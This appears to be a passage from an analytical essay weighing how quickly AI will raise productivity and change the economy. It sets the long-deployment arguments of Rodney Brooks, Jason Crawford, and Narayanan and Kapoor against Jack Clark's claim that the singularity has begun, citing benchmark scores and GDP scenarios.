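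We would expect a flat share at this stage if AI were following the same path as electricity, but also if it had little to offer most companies. Electricity and computing each took about 25 years to raise productivity after reaching 1 percent of use in the typical industry. Twenty-five years from ChatGPT's launch is 2047, so four years of profit figures are too few to tell a slow success from a failure.

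### Reasons to expect decades

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames bad forecasts on people confusing four processes that take different lengths of time. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, though neural networks took about 60. Hype can then spread within months. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment, as he says it did with home electricity and container shipping.

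Self-driving cars are his best example. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed one on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis on a California highway. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

Brooks also explains why fast and slow change can seem contradictory. Once a technique works in the laboratory, researchers often improve it about every six months, which makes everything seem to be moving that fast. The doubling times from METR and Epoch describe this phase of improvement, while the Census and McKinsey figures describe deployment.

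When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people who think "this time is different" always make the same mistake. His answer is too sweeping, because adoption lags have shortened and the climb from 10 to 90 percent probably has too. A forecaster who expects AI to spread faster than electricity is therefore only continuing a trend. Brooks's answer is better supported for the changes that follow adoption, such as gains in productivity, which show no such speed-up.

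Unlike Brooks, Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, agrees with readers who say that instant communication and AI's own help with invention will make this transition faster than earlier ones, but he still expects it to take decades. He compares today's AI with early steam engines, which could not produce smooth rotary motion. People used the engines for the jobs they could do, and the engines improved in the meantime.

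Crawford also notes that a new technology can at first increase the use of the old one. Railways replaced horses over long distances but needed them to carry goods to and from the station, and the American agricultural census of 1860 noted the increase in horses. AI could similarly raise demand for people to carry out the steps it can't yet do. Crawford's forecast is hard to test because, as one reader pointed out, he does not say what would mark the end of the transition.

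Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from useful applications and from their adoption by people and organisations. They expect adoption to determine the pace of change, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people must first learn to trust a system and institutions must change their rules. Their argument is more about the economy than about laboratories, and it does not rule out rapid progress in research that computers can check. Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them, but that result does not rule out such progress either.

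### Clark's claim that the singularity has begun

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that "the singularity is here". He published the lecture in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026), and explains in *Import AI 480* that he means a period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. This definition is close to Vinge's and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

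His main evidence is AI's performance on expert problems. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions from many academic fields, rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 to 94 percent in about two years. In a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra disputed several of the official answers. The physicists checked their work, found subtle errors in it, and raised the model's score to 49.

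These results are impressive evidence of ability on problems with definite answers, but weaker evidence about the pace of science, since a test score can't go above 100 percent whatever happens to research. Clark's definition compares how fast knowledge grows with how fast people understand it, and he measures neither rate. In a later example that is closer to what he means, the start-up Physical Superintelligence reported that its AI system proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and a computer program verified it before people had worked through the argument.

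Clark expects AI to reverse the long decline in research productivity. He imagines each of the world's ten million or so scientists directing a hundred virtual ones, for a total of a billion. The amount of research on computer chips doubled about every 11 years, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take more than 70 years. But a hundred virtual scientists would match a hundred human ones only if they had equally good judgement and enough equipment for their experiments.

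He also cites a scenario from Anthropic in which American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly. Output was roughly $32 trillion in 2026, so the scenario implies growth of about 8 percent a year. Clark does not say whether the $44 trillion figure allows for inflation. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent because the physical world resists digital change.

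The lecture keeps much of that caution. Clark warns that there are too few laboratories to test what AI proposes, and that many new drug candidates will do little good if only a few can go through trials. His account implies that AI could be making discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, faster than people can understand them long before patients notice any difference.
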